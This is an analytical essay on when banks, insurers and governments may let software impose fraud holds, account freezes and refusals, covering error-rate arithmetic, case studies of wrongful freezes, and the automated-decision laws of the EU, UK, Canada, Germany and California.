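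The longer a hold will last, the more likely fraud should be before the software stops a payment. Suppose a suspicious payment is for $1,000 and the victim could expect to recover 9% of it, as in Brazil. Letting a fraud through then costs the victim $910 on average. If a wrong hold lasts an hour and causes an honest customer $5 worth of trouble, the hold is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 5/(910 + 5), or about 0.5%. If it lasts a week and costs the customer $200, the probability must be above 200/(910 + 200), or about 18%.

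*Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on removing personal data from payments made by AI agents, argues for tolerating false alarms in any system where "false negatives are irreversible and false positives are recoverable". In the system it describes, a false alarm replaces one field with a placeholder and the payment still goes through. A fraud hold stops the payment, so whether a false alarm is recoverable depends on what happens next.

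### Most holds hit honest customers

Suppose a bank processes 1 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software holds 800 of the fraudulent payments (80%) and 4,995 of the 999,000 honest ones (0.5%). About 86% of the 5,795 holds are therefore on honest payments.

The software is not especially bad, since it leaves 99.5% of honest payments alone. Most of its holds are wrong because honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1. If fraud is rarer, the same software produces an even higher share of wrong holds:

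| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Correct holds per million payments | Wrong holds per million payments | Share of holds that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 4,995 | 86% |
| 0.03% | 240 | 4,999 | 95% |
| 0.0056% | 45 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last two rates come from Pix. Customers contested 0.03% of transactions in 2025, and banks accepted the claim in 0.0056% of all transactions, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. The true fraud rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.0056%, because some victims never report it.

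Even with a high share of wrong holds, the software can do more good than harm if the bank lifts the wrong ones quickly. If every payment in the 0.1% example is for $1,000, the 800 correct holds save victims 800 × $910 = $728,000. If the bank lifts wrong holds within an hour, they cost honest customers $5 each, or about $25,000 in total. If it takes a week, they cost $200 each, or about $1 million in total, which is more than the correct holds save.

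The saving also depends on the hold preventing the fraud. A customer persuaded by a scammer may insist on paying. In their simulator, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that an analyst refuses 55% of payments that scammers persuade customers to make, compared with 85% when a thief has taken over the account. Both figures are guesses because no public data exist. At 55%, the saving in the example falls to about $400,000.

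Reviewing every flagged payment before stopping it would take more than 20,000 full-time analysts at the scale of Pix, which handled about 5.9 billion payments a month in 2025. At 5,795 flags per million payments and six minutes per flag, the reviews would take about 3.4 million hours a month. Analysts would also have to reach each case before the customer lost patience.

### What the published error rates mean

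Companies seldom define the figures they report, which makes them hard to compare with this example. According to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), PayPal reported a false-positive rate below 5% in 2022. If this means the software flags up to 5% of honest payments, the example would have up to 49,950 wrong holds. If it means up to 5% of flags are wrong, the example would have at most about 42 wrong holds alongside 800 correct ones.

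The same paper repeats a 2021 claim by Mastercard that clients who used its scoring system had 30% fewer *false declines*, which are honest card payments that the bank refuses. That could be a fall from 10,000 to 7,000 or from 100 to 70, and the figure doesn't measure how many refused customers paid with another card.

Even the bank may not know its error rate. When it refuses a payment, it never sees whether the payment would have been fraudulent, and an honest customer who gives up and pays another way looks much like a fraudster who has been scared off. The bank has to investigate a sample of its holds to tell them apart. Zeimarani and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulator records whether each transaction is fraudulent.

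### From a declined card to a closed account

Banks can restrict a customer in several ways, from declining one payment to closing the account. The table ranks four of these restrictions from most to least reversible. It describes the usual case, but a card declined at a petrol station at night can do more harm than a two-day delay to a transfer between savings accounts.

| Restriction | What undoing it involves | Typical time to undo | Where people usually step in |
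|---|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | The customer tries again or uses another card | Minutes | After the decline, if the customer calls |
| Delayed transfer | The bank releases the payment | Minutes to days | During the delay |
| Frozen account | The bank restores access to all the money | Weeks or months in the cases below | Before or after the freeze, depending on the bank |
| Closed account | The bank reopens it, or the customer finds another bank | Months | Often before the closure |

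A wrongly declined card payment is the easiest mistake to correct, partly because the customer is there and notices at once. Mastercard's and PayPal's systems both automate decisions that are easy to correct. Mastercard's produces a risk score that card issuers and shops can act on immediately. PayPal's automatically blocks high-risk payments, where its assessment is most certain, and sends suspicious ones to staff for review.

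Closures seem to involve people more often. The FCA's review of how British firms close accounts, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), drew some of its cases from the papers of firms' "exit committees". It also found that staff at some firms had recorded the reason for many closures as "other". So a committee doesn't guarantee a considered decision, or at least not one that anyone can check later.

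Freezes have caused the most trouble, partly because they often cover far more money than the bank suspects is fraudulent. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected that a single deposit was fraudulent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank that customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank agreed to pay over $160 million to more than 1 million customers, or roughly $160 each.

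The order describes a system that flagged accounts for employees to review, although the CFPB blamed "a faulty automated filter's determination" in a press summary. This human review didn't prevent the harm. An employee who rightly suspected a $300 cheque would still have locked the customer out of the other $4,000 in the account.

Wells Fargo later switched to holding only the suspect deposit when that was enough to prevent further fraud, and the order required it to continue. The CFPB has since ended the order, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reports. India's central bank proposed a similar limit in September 2026. Banks would freeze only the disputed funds in suspected cyber fraud, and customers would have 20 days to prove that the transactions were genuine before the case went to the police, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over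 Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). Holding less money reduces the harm to customers when the software is wrong, but it doesn't make the software more accurate.

A suspicion of fraud can also affect a customer after the hold ends. In Brazil, a bank that marks a customer as involved in fraud must reject all of that customer's Pix payments except refunds, and the mark lasts five years. Since September 2026 the customer has been able to contest the mark and get a decision within seven days. That right probably matters more than how quickly the bank releases any single payment.

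### How the harm grows

A hypothetical plasterer has two employees and £9,000 in the bank. On the 25th of the month, the bank's software freezes the account because of a large payment from a new client.

If someone lifts the freeze within an hour, the plasterer has lost only the time spent on a phone call. After a day, a builders' merchant has refused the plasterer's card and work has stopped. By the fourth day, neither employee has received their wages, so one has missed a rent payment. After two weeks, the plasterer owes late fees on a van and has borrowed money from a relative. After a month, one employee has left and the client has hired someone else. The bank then returns the full £9,000, so its books show no loss to the customer beyond a little interest.

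The harm from an account freeze jumps on the days when wages or rent are due. A three-day freeze over payday may do more damage than a ten-day freeze in the middle of the month. Banks can often see these dates in the account history, so they could first review freezes on accounts where wages or rent are about to go out.

HSBC similarly froze a British couple's joint accounts in April 2025. The wife, a full-time carer, later said they had borrowed money from family and friends to buy food. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6125002*, the bank cancelled the direct debit for their mortgage, which was also with HSBC. The wife said the bank kept chasing them for mortgage and credit card payments while it held their money. HSBC also decided to close the accounts, and cheques for the balances arrived towards the end of August. It is unclear whether software or staff first flagged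 the accounts. The ombudsman accepted that the freeze had caused distress but found that HSBC had acted fairly, and awarded no compensation.

Some freezes last much longer. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, Horn was suing to get the money back. This is Horn's account of an unresolved dispute, but going eighteen months without its cash harms a business in ways that a favourable judgment may not fully repair.

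### How many accounts banks freeze

The FCA collected figures from 34 British firms for July 2022 to June 2023. The middle half of firms suspended between 0.1% and 2.3% of personal accounts and closed between 0.2% and 3.4%, according to the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023). At those rates, a bank with 1 million personal accounts would suspend between 1,000 and 23,000 a year. Inactivity and concerns about financial crime were the two most common reasons for restricting an account, so these figures don't measure how often firms froze accounts over suspected fraud, or how often they did so wrongly.

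Complaints give a rough idea of how often banks get these decisions wrong. The ombudsman received 3,858 complaints linked to account closures in 2023/24 and upheld 36%, up from 27% or less in earlier years, according to City AM's *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. Customers who complain are not a random sample, so this doesn't mean that 36% of closures were wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) reports 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, but this figure is even less informative here because it includes every kind of complaint about those accounts.

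The FCA paid less attention to suspensions than to closures in its 2024 follow-up. It reasoned that a suspension is "revocable", so the harm can be limited, though it acknowledged that suspensions can cause significant harm. That reasoning is sound for a freeze that the bank reviews within a day, but it applies much less to cases like that of the couple at HSBC, who had no access to their money for months.

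### An automatic freeze that customers couldn't lift

Bank of America ran a fully automatic freeze on a large scale in 2020 and 2021. It issued prepaid cards carrying unemployment benefits for 12 American states, including California. During the pandemic, reports of unauthorised transactions on these cards surged, and many were false claims by criminals. The bank had been investigating such reports by checking where the transaction took place, looking at cash machine footage or contacting the cardholder.

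According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced these steps on 28 September 2020 with a filter that used three indicators. If a report met any of them, the system automatically rejected the claim and froze the cardholder's account. A person who reported a theft could therefore also lose access to their remaining benefits. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud required a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

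Each freeze was technically easy to lift, but the bank made the errors hard to find and correct:

- It sent Californian cardholders letters rejecting their claims without mentioning the freeze. From December it sent a separate letter several days after the freeze, and some people never got one.
- Cardholders generally had to prove their identity to California's employment department. In August 2020 that department was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls.
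- The main exception was for people who claimed hardship and whose complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

People went weeks or months without benefits. Some incurred late fees, and some faced eviction or the loss of their cars. In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks that it lifted once the cardholder proved their identity to the bank itself. It kept the automatic filter for almost three more months. The filter was no more accurate, but the change addressed the most urgent problem because customers could now get a block lifted quickly.

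Regulators fined Bank of America $225 million, according to CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million* reports that a Minneapolis-based bank later settled similar allegations about tens of thousands of frozen benefit cards.

The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took back credits it had called permanent. Reversibility didn't protect cardholders who had spent the money, and they would have been better off if the bank couldn't easily reverse its decision to pay them.

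### Time limits on holds

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline, the end of the next business day, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). This gives them four business days in total. If a payment is ordered on a Monday, the bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday and must decide by the end of Friday. If it is ordered on a Thursday, the bank can delay it until the following Wednesday.

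The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions for delaying a payment. The bank must suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to release the payment. It must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, so a system that only detects departures from a customer's habits doesn't provide enough grounds for a delay. Under the guidance, banks are to take account of automated assessments, and they don't need a person to review a payment before delaying it. But the FCA thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, for example by phone.

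According to TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes*, the bank must cover any interest or charges the customer becomes liable for because of the delay, even if the bank acted lawfully. Under the FCA's guidance, this includes late-payment charges from other companies but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A bank that delayed the rent payment in the earlier example would owe the $60 late fee, but apparently nothing under this rule for the loss of the flat.

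British banks must also reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money to fraudsters. They therefore bear much of the loss from missed fraud but only part of the loss from wrong holds, which gives them a reason to hold more payments than is best for customers overall. The time limit partly offsets this by preventing long delays.

Brazil sets much shorter limits on holding outgoing payments. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulator, a payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it by then. A receiving bank can block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours.

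The British four-day limit on delaying payments doesn't cover a bank that suspects its own customer. For frozen accounts, the FCA expects an investigation "in a reasonable timeframe" but gives no number of days, even though a freeze usually does more harm than a delayed payment. A fixed deadline for every freeze would be hard to defend, since some investigations depend on the police. The rules could still require a bank to justify the freeze again every week or two and allow payments for food and rent in the meantime.

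### What banks may tell the customer

When a British bank delays a payment under the 2024 rule, it has until the end of the next business day to tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and what the payer can do to help. This duty doesn't apply if the bank comes to suspect that the payer is complicit, or if the law forbids it to explain. The law does so mainly through the ban on *tipping off*, which means alerting someone to a report or investigation of money laundering.

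Customers with frozen accounts often learn much less. In the HSBC case, the ombudsman ruled that the bank did not have to give a reason, and accepted some of its evidence in confidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5917468*, the ombudsman also found that Santander did not have to warn a customer before blocking her account. Santander gave her 60 days' notice of closure, but because she couldn't use the account during that time, the ombudsman treated it as an immediate closure. In 2023 the British government was pursuing a plan to lengthen the notice period for closures to 90 days, which would have given her 30 more days' notice but not the use of her account.

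In Russia, too, a study found that banks gave no reason for 20% of blocks, according to BFM.ru's *Исследование* (2026). The researchers proposed requiring banks to label any block that AI decided.

Some secrecy is justified, because a money launderer who learns of an investigation can move the remaining money. But secrecy also prevents honest customers from correcting mistakes. If the software has confused the plasterer's client with a known fraudster of the same name, the plasterer could clear this up with one document, but only after learning of the problem. An ombudsman can see the bank's evidence but works slowly. The couple at HSBC had until May 2026 to accept or reject a decision about a freeze that began in April 2025.

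### When reversibility justifies automation

Reversible decisions are safe to automate only if someone detects the error and lifts the hold before serious harm occurs. Bank of America could have lifted any of its freezes in seconds, but that gave little protection to a cardholder who didn't know about the freeze or couldn't get through on the phone. The ability to release the money therefore doesn't by itself make a hold reversible in practice, which depends mostly on what the deployer does after the decision.

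Average release times can hide long holds. Suppose nine in ten of the 4,995 honest customers in the earlier example confirm their payment by text message, get it released within an hour and lose $5 each. The other 500 miss the message, wait a week and lose $200 each. The first group loses about $22,000 in total and the second $100,000. A bank that reports only the typical release time would leave out the customers who bear more than 80% of the harm. Those customers are likely to include people who are ill, travelling or unable to use a smartphone.

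A hold is safest to automate when it expires unless a person extends it, because an honest customer then gets the money even if nobody notices the mistake. But frauds that nobody reviews also go through. Simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues suggest that good staffing can keep the number of unreviewed frauds small. When the simulated bank matched its analysts' shifts to when alerts arrived, the share of alerts that expired without a decision fell from 52% to 2%, with no increase in total working hours.

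Letting a hold expire automatically suits a delayed payment better than a frozen account, because unfreezing the account could let a thief empty it overnight. A bank that freezes an account automatically should therefore have a person review the freeze within a day or so, before the next wages or rent fall due. If it lacks the staff for that, it should freeze fewer accounts or hold only the suspicious payments.

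## Legal tests: sorting decisions by their effect on people

A bank that can undo a freeze within a day may still be legally barred from letting software impose it. American state laws on health coverage set rules of this kind for one industry. General laws set them for most deployers in a jurisdiction, or for all of a government's departments, and many of them sort decisions by how seriously they affect someone. None of the general laws described below contains a money limit like the ones insurers use.

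### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22, reproduced in DPO Centre's *Article 22*, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so a deployer needs an exception even when no customer objects. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects the ban with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision, an aim that has little to do with the machine's accuracy.

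A decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person is involved. According to the summary in Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*, European regulators' guidelines place a decision outside Article 22 only if a person weighs factors besides the system's recommendation, and a token gesture doesn't count. Draft-and-sign decisions can therefore still be solely automated in law if the reviewer signs everything.

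The decision must also have a serious enough effect. A *legal effect* changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an office refuses a benefit that a statute provides. The usual example of a *similarly significant* effect is software rejecting an online loan application. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, older guidance from the British data protection regulator, accepts that tailoring an advert to someone is a decision about them, but the restriction covers it only if the effect is serious. The restriction's wording sets no minimum size for a legal effect, so if a marketplace's guarantee gives buyers a contractual right to a refund, wrongly refusing $90 arguably has a legal effect.

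A deployer can rely on any of three exceptions:

1. *Contract.* The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. An insurer has a contract with every claimant, but it may struggle to show that only software could decide the claims.
2. *Law.* EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions the prevention of fraud and tax evasion.
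3. *Explicit consent.* The person agrees. This is weak ground for an insurer that won't handle a claim otherwise, because consent has to be free.

A deployer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between good and bad outcomes. The EU's parallel rule for police work refers to an "adverse" legal effect, but Article 22 leaves that word out. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has an exception for insurers whose automated decision grants the customer's request, which suggests that German legislators thought even a favourable decision might need permission. The exception lets insurers automate approvals more freely than refusals.

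### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

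The judgment matters to any deployer that buys scores from another company, as many banks do to detect fraud. A bank can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee takes the final step, and the seller of the score may need its own exception. An insurer's fraud score that only sends a claim to a handler is probably not a decision, unless the handler nearly always refuses the claims it flags.

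The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. But a high refusal rate does not show how staff used the score. If a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may have read all 100 files and found three good risks, or they may have refused everyone without reading the files and then reversed three decisions when applicants complained. Only in the first case did staff treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, and distinguishing the two requires finding out what they read.

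### The EU's proposal and Britain's new law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also let a deployer use the contract exception even when a person could make the same decision. An insurer, for example, would no longer have to explain why its claims handlers couldn't decide the claims themselves.

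EU governments' negotiators received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the text appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply", with a provisional deal reached on the AI half on 7 May. The GDPR changes are in the other half. Article 22 remains in force, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, and a deployer would be unwise to base its rules for automating decisions on proposed wording that the Council has already tried to drop.

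Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced this part of it. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) substitutes four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. The threshold is still a legal or similarly significant effect. The statute now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision that gets only a token human review still counts as solely automated.

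The main change is that a British deployer may now generally automate a significant decision without fitting it into one of the three exceptions. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new regime as permission with safeguards, except where the decision involves special category data, such as health information. The deployer must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

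British customers therefore keep much the same remedies as before, but deployers no longer have to justify automating a decision. This may change little for an insurer that already relied on the contract exception. It matters more to a deployer that could show neither necessity nor free consent. FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* explains that ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so the legal tests may change again.

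### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government uses four impact levels for decisions by its own departments. The table combines the definitions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 version) with the score ranges in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Score | Who may decide |
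|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision |

The government amended the Directive in June 2025, and departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*. The amended version still requires human intervention only at Level III and above (Button, *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*).

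A department finds a project's level by answering 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what it has done to reduce that risk, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points in the second set, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. For example, a project with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 points for its precautions, it can cut the 95 to about 81, or 48%. That moves the project to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

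Rewarding precautions gives departments a reason to take them. But the precautions include consultations, privacy assessments and audit trails, none of which requires a person to review a case before the decision. A department can do all of them well and still have a system that wrongly refuses people.

The weights are also odd for a scheme that defines its levels by the effect on people. Questions about impact, including reversibility and duration, carry at most 52 points, while questions about the data carry 55. A project with the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, and zero for everything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and land in Level II. No real project would score zero for everything else, but a grave decision made from simple data could still end up at a lower level than the Directive's description of it suggests. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring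 option when they don't know an answer, which makes a system look safer than it may be. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give them a reason to find out.

In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed bringing the definitions closer to the questionnaire by adding the system's context and data to the description of each level (*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). That would make the scheme more consistent, but it would also mix the harm of a wrong decision with its likelihood. These call for different remedies, because better data can make a mistake less likely without making it any easier to undo.

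Reversibility is as hard to judge here as it was for banks. Suppose software suspends a $900 monthly benefit for four weeks while it checks someone's address. The department can pay the arrears in full, so an official may reasonably choose "likely reversible and short-term". That answer points to Level II, where software can decide alone. But if the person has lost a flat in the meantime, Level III describes the effect better. The department fills in the form before any of this happens, and Button notes that nobody independently verifies the level.

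The Directive is broader than Article 22 in that it also applies to systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists tools that estimate the probability of fraud or summarise a client's file as within scope. It excludes systems that apply a plain statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which runs the tax system and is one of the country's largest users of such software.

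The Directive gives an applicant refused by a department less protection than a statute would. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that instruments of this kind bind officials internally, through administrative penalties, but give outsiders no rights. Courts can still review the individual decision, but the applicant would probably have to argue that the process was unfair, and couldn't win simply by showing that the system belonged at Level III.

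### Germany's test of discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The act's effect on people is not part of the test. An authority usually has discretion where the law says it "may" do something. It has a margin of assessment where officials judge for themselves whether someone meets a loose standard, such as being suitable for a post.

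A town might have to issue a resident's parking permit to anyone who lives in the zone, owns a car and pays €30. If a regulation allows it, software can decide these applications. If the town "may" waive the fee in cases of hardship, a person has to decide whether to waive it, although only €30 is at stake. A tax bill for €30,000 may involve no discretion, and separate provisions in German tax law let software issue it when an official has no reason to look at the case.

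The test makes more sense as a rule about authority than as a way to prevent harm, a purpose for which it looks perverse. The objection to letting an AI arbitrator choose between lawful results is similar. When a legislature leaves a choice open, it has asked an official to make that choice, no matter how well software might choose.

Even when a decision involves no discretion, the facts can be hard to establish. Whether someone lives in the parking zone has only one right answer, but an applicant who splits the week between two flats may have trouble proving it. Germany sensibly also requires authorities that automate welfare decisions to take account of relevant facts the person reports that the automatic procedure would not have picked up.

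### California's list

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. A business must notify people before it uses the technology for a significant decision, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. In some cases it doesn't have to offer the opt-out, for example if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision.

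The rules define significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. This list is easier to apply than the phrase "similarly significant", because a business can look up whether its product is on it. But the list doesn't account for how much money is at stake. It covers turning down a $90 instalment plan but not refusing an $80,000 claim after a house fire, because the agency removed insurance, which an earlier draft had included.

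### Three refusals under five laws

Suppose three companies let software decide against individual customers without a person reviewing the decision first. A marketplace refuses a $90 refund, a bank freezes an account for two weeks, and an insurer denies a claim for storm damage to a home. The table gives the likely legal result for each, although courts have settled few of these points.

| Law | $90 refund refused | Two-week account freeze | Home insurance claim denied |
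|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Doubtful: small effect, but perhaps a contractual right | Forbidden without an exception; a fraud law may supply one | Forbidden without an exception; the insurer would probably plead contract |
| UK, 2025 Act | Allowed, with safeguards if the effect is significant | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards; stricter if it relies on health data |
| Canada, Directive | Outside its scope; a similar public decision might be Level I | Outside its scope; similar public decision Level II or III | Outside its scope; similar public decision Level II or III |
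| Germany, section 35a | Outside its scope: not a public authority | Outside its scope; a public body would need legal authority and no discretion | Outside its scope; judging the cause of damage need not involve discretion |
| California, 2025 rules | Not on the list | Arguably on the list, but an exemption for data under federal financial privacy law probably applies | Not on the list |

A deployer using the cost rule would probably automate the refund first because the sum is small. The European test gives the same result, but it is based on the effect on the person rather than the sum. The two differ on the freeze, which a bank may think costs it little because the money never leaves the account. Someone who can't pay rent for two weeks has a strong argument that the effect is significant.

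The European and British rules protect individuals but not companies, with some arbitrary results. Article 22 can apply to a freeze if the plasterer in the earlier example trades in their own name, but probably not if the £9,000 belongs to the plasterer's company, even though the same two employees go unpaid. In a marketplace dispute, a buyer may have rights against the automatic refusal of a refund, while an incorporated seller has none against the automatic granting of one.

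### Does "solely" invite a token reviewer?

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in these laws. Review before a decision is made can take the decision out of the "solely automated" category, while review on request is one of the safeguards for decisions that stay in it. A deployer can therefore escape the duty to offer review on request by claiming that a person reviews its decisions before they are made.

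An organisation can save a lot of money by having staff glance at decisions instead of offering proper reviews. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims a year and pays staff $36 an hour. If a clerk glances at every denial for 20 seconds, that takes about 56 hours and costs $2,000. If the denials are fully automated and 8% of customers ask for a proper half-hour review, that takes 400 hours and costs $14,400. If the law counted the glance as human involvement, the insurer would save money by giving customers the worse arrangement. Those customers might lose the right to human intervention under Article 22, although, as LOTI notes, other laws may still require some review.

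Regulators have tried to close this route by defining what a reviewer must do. In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses* (2026), slides from a privacy professionals' association, gives the same three conditions and adds that rubber-stamping does not count. Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, includes in its list of wrong assumptions the idea that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system.

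These definitions make a cursory human review unlawful but don't make it easy to detect. A draft impact assessment by the British regulator, ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Dropping "solely" would remove the temptation, and Canada's Directive comes close by also covering systems that assist human decision-makers. But dropping the word would also bring in far more systems. In public administration, automated systems mostly inform and support officials instead of making the final decision, according to *When is a decision automated*. Applying the full set of duties to every such tool would be expensive. It seems a better compromise to require assessment and disclosure for all the tools, with stricter duties as the likely harm grows. EDPS (2026) likewise recommends oversight in proportion to risk.

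### Lawful and justified

A British bank whose automatic freezes met none of the three exceptions was breaking the law on 4 February 2026. From the next day, it could legally run the same software on the same customers if it offered the safeguards. The error rate and the harm from a wrong freeze had not changed, so the new law determines only whether the bank may use the software, not whether the software is good enough to use.

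Article 22 also sets no maximum error rate. With a customer's valid consent, an insurer could use a system that wrongly denies 6% of claims if it met its other duties, while a system that wrongly denies 0.1% would be unlawful if no exception applied. Canada requires departments to test their systems and monitor results, but a low error rate doesn't by itself allow a department to remove the person from Level III decisions.

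Legal tests based on how a decision affects the customer focus on the person who bears the consequences of a mistake, which deployers' own criteria tend not to do. Deployers also don't get to write the legal tests. These are good reasons to use the legal threshold as a minimum even where the law doesn't apply, such as for a small company's account.

The test is hard to build into a gate, though, because it depends on the effect on one person, while a gate routes a whole decision class. Suppose a marketplace refuses 100,000 refunds a year, each of about $90, and 3% of the buyers need the money to pay a bill. Then 3,000 of the refusals may be significant, but the marketplace could identify them only by asking about buyers' finances. It could instead offer the safeguards to every buyer. If 5% asked for a human review, at $12 a case, the reviews would cost $60,000 a year, or 60 cents per refusal.

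## Appeal: whether later correction can replace earlier review

The marketplace that offers human review to every refused buyer would pay for 5,000 reviews a year instead of 100,000. If appeals corrected mistakes as well as advance checks do, a deployer could automate its refusals and save most of the staff time. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Someone can find a wrong decision after it has taken effect.
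2. The people harmed by wrong decisions will appeal.
3. Whoever hears the appeals will decide them correctly, and soon enough to undo the harm.

The first premise is often true, because a refused customer may have information the software lacks, such as the correct date on a receipt it misread. But it holds only for mistakes that harm someone who can spot them. Customers have no reason to appeal a payment they should not have received, and a customer refused because of a secret fraud score can't tell what went wrong. The other two premises depend on what people and organisations do.

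### How many errors appeals correct

Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *p* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *s* the chance that a justified appeal succeeds. Appeals correct a share *ps* of the errors, so the share of decisions that stay wrong is *e*(1 − *ps*).

Suppose software refuses 100,000 claims and 5% of the refusals are wrong. If 10% of the 5,000 people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 400 errors and leave 4,600. The error rate falls from 5% to 4.6%.

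| Wronged people who appeal (*p*) | Justified appeals that succeed (*s*) | Errors corrected, of 5,000 | Error rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 40 | 4.96% |
| 10% | 80% | 400 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 500 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 800 | 4.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 2,000 | 3% |

When few people appeal, better reviewers make little difference. In this example, perfect reviewers would correct 100 more errors, while doubling the number of wronged people who appeal would correct 400 more.

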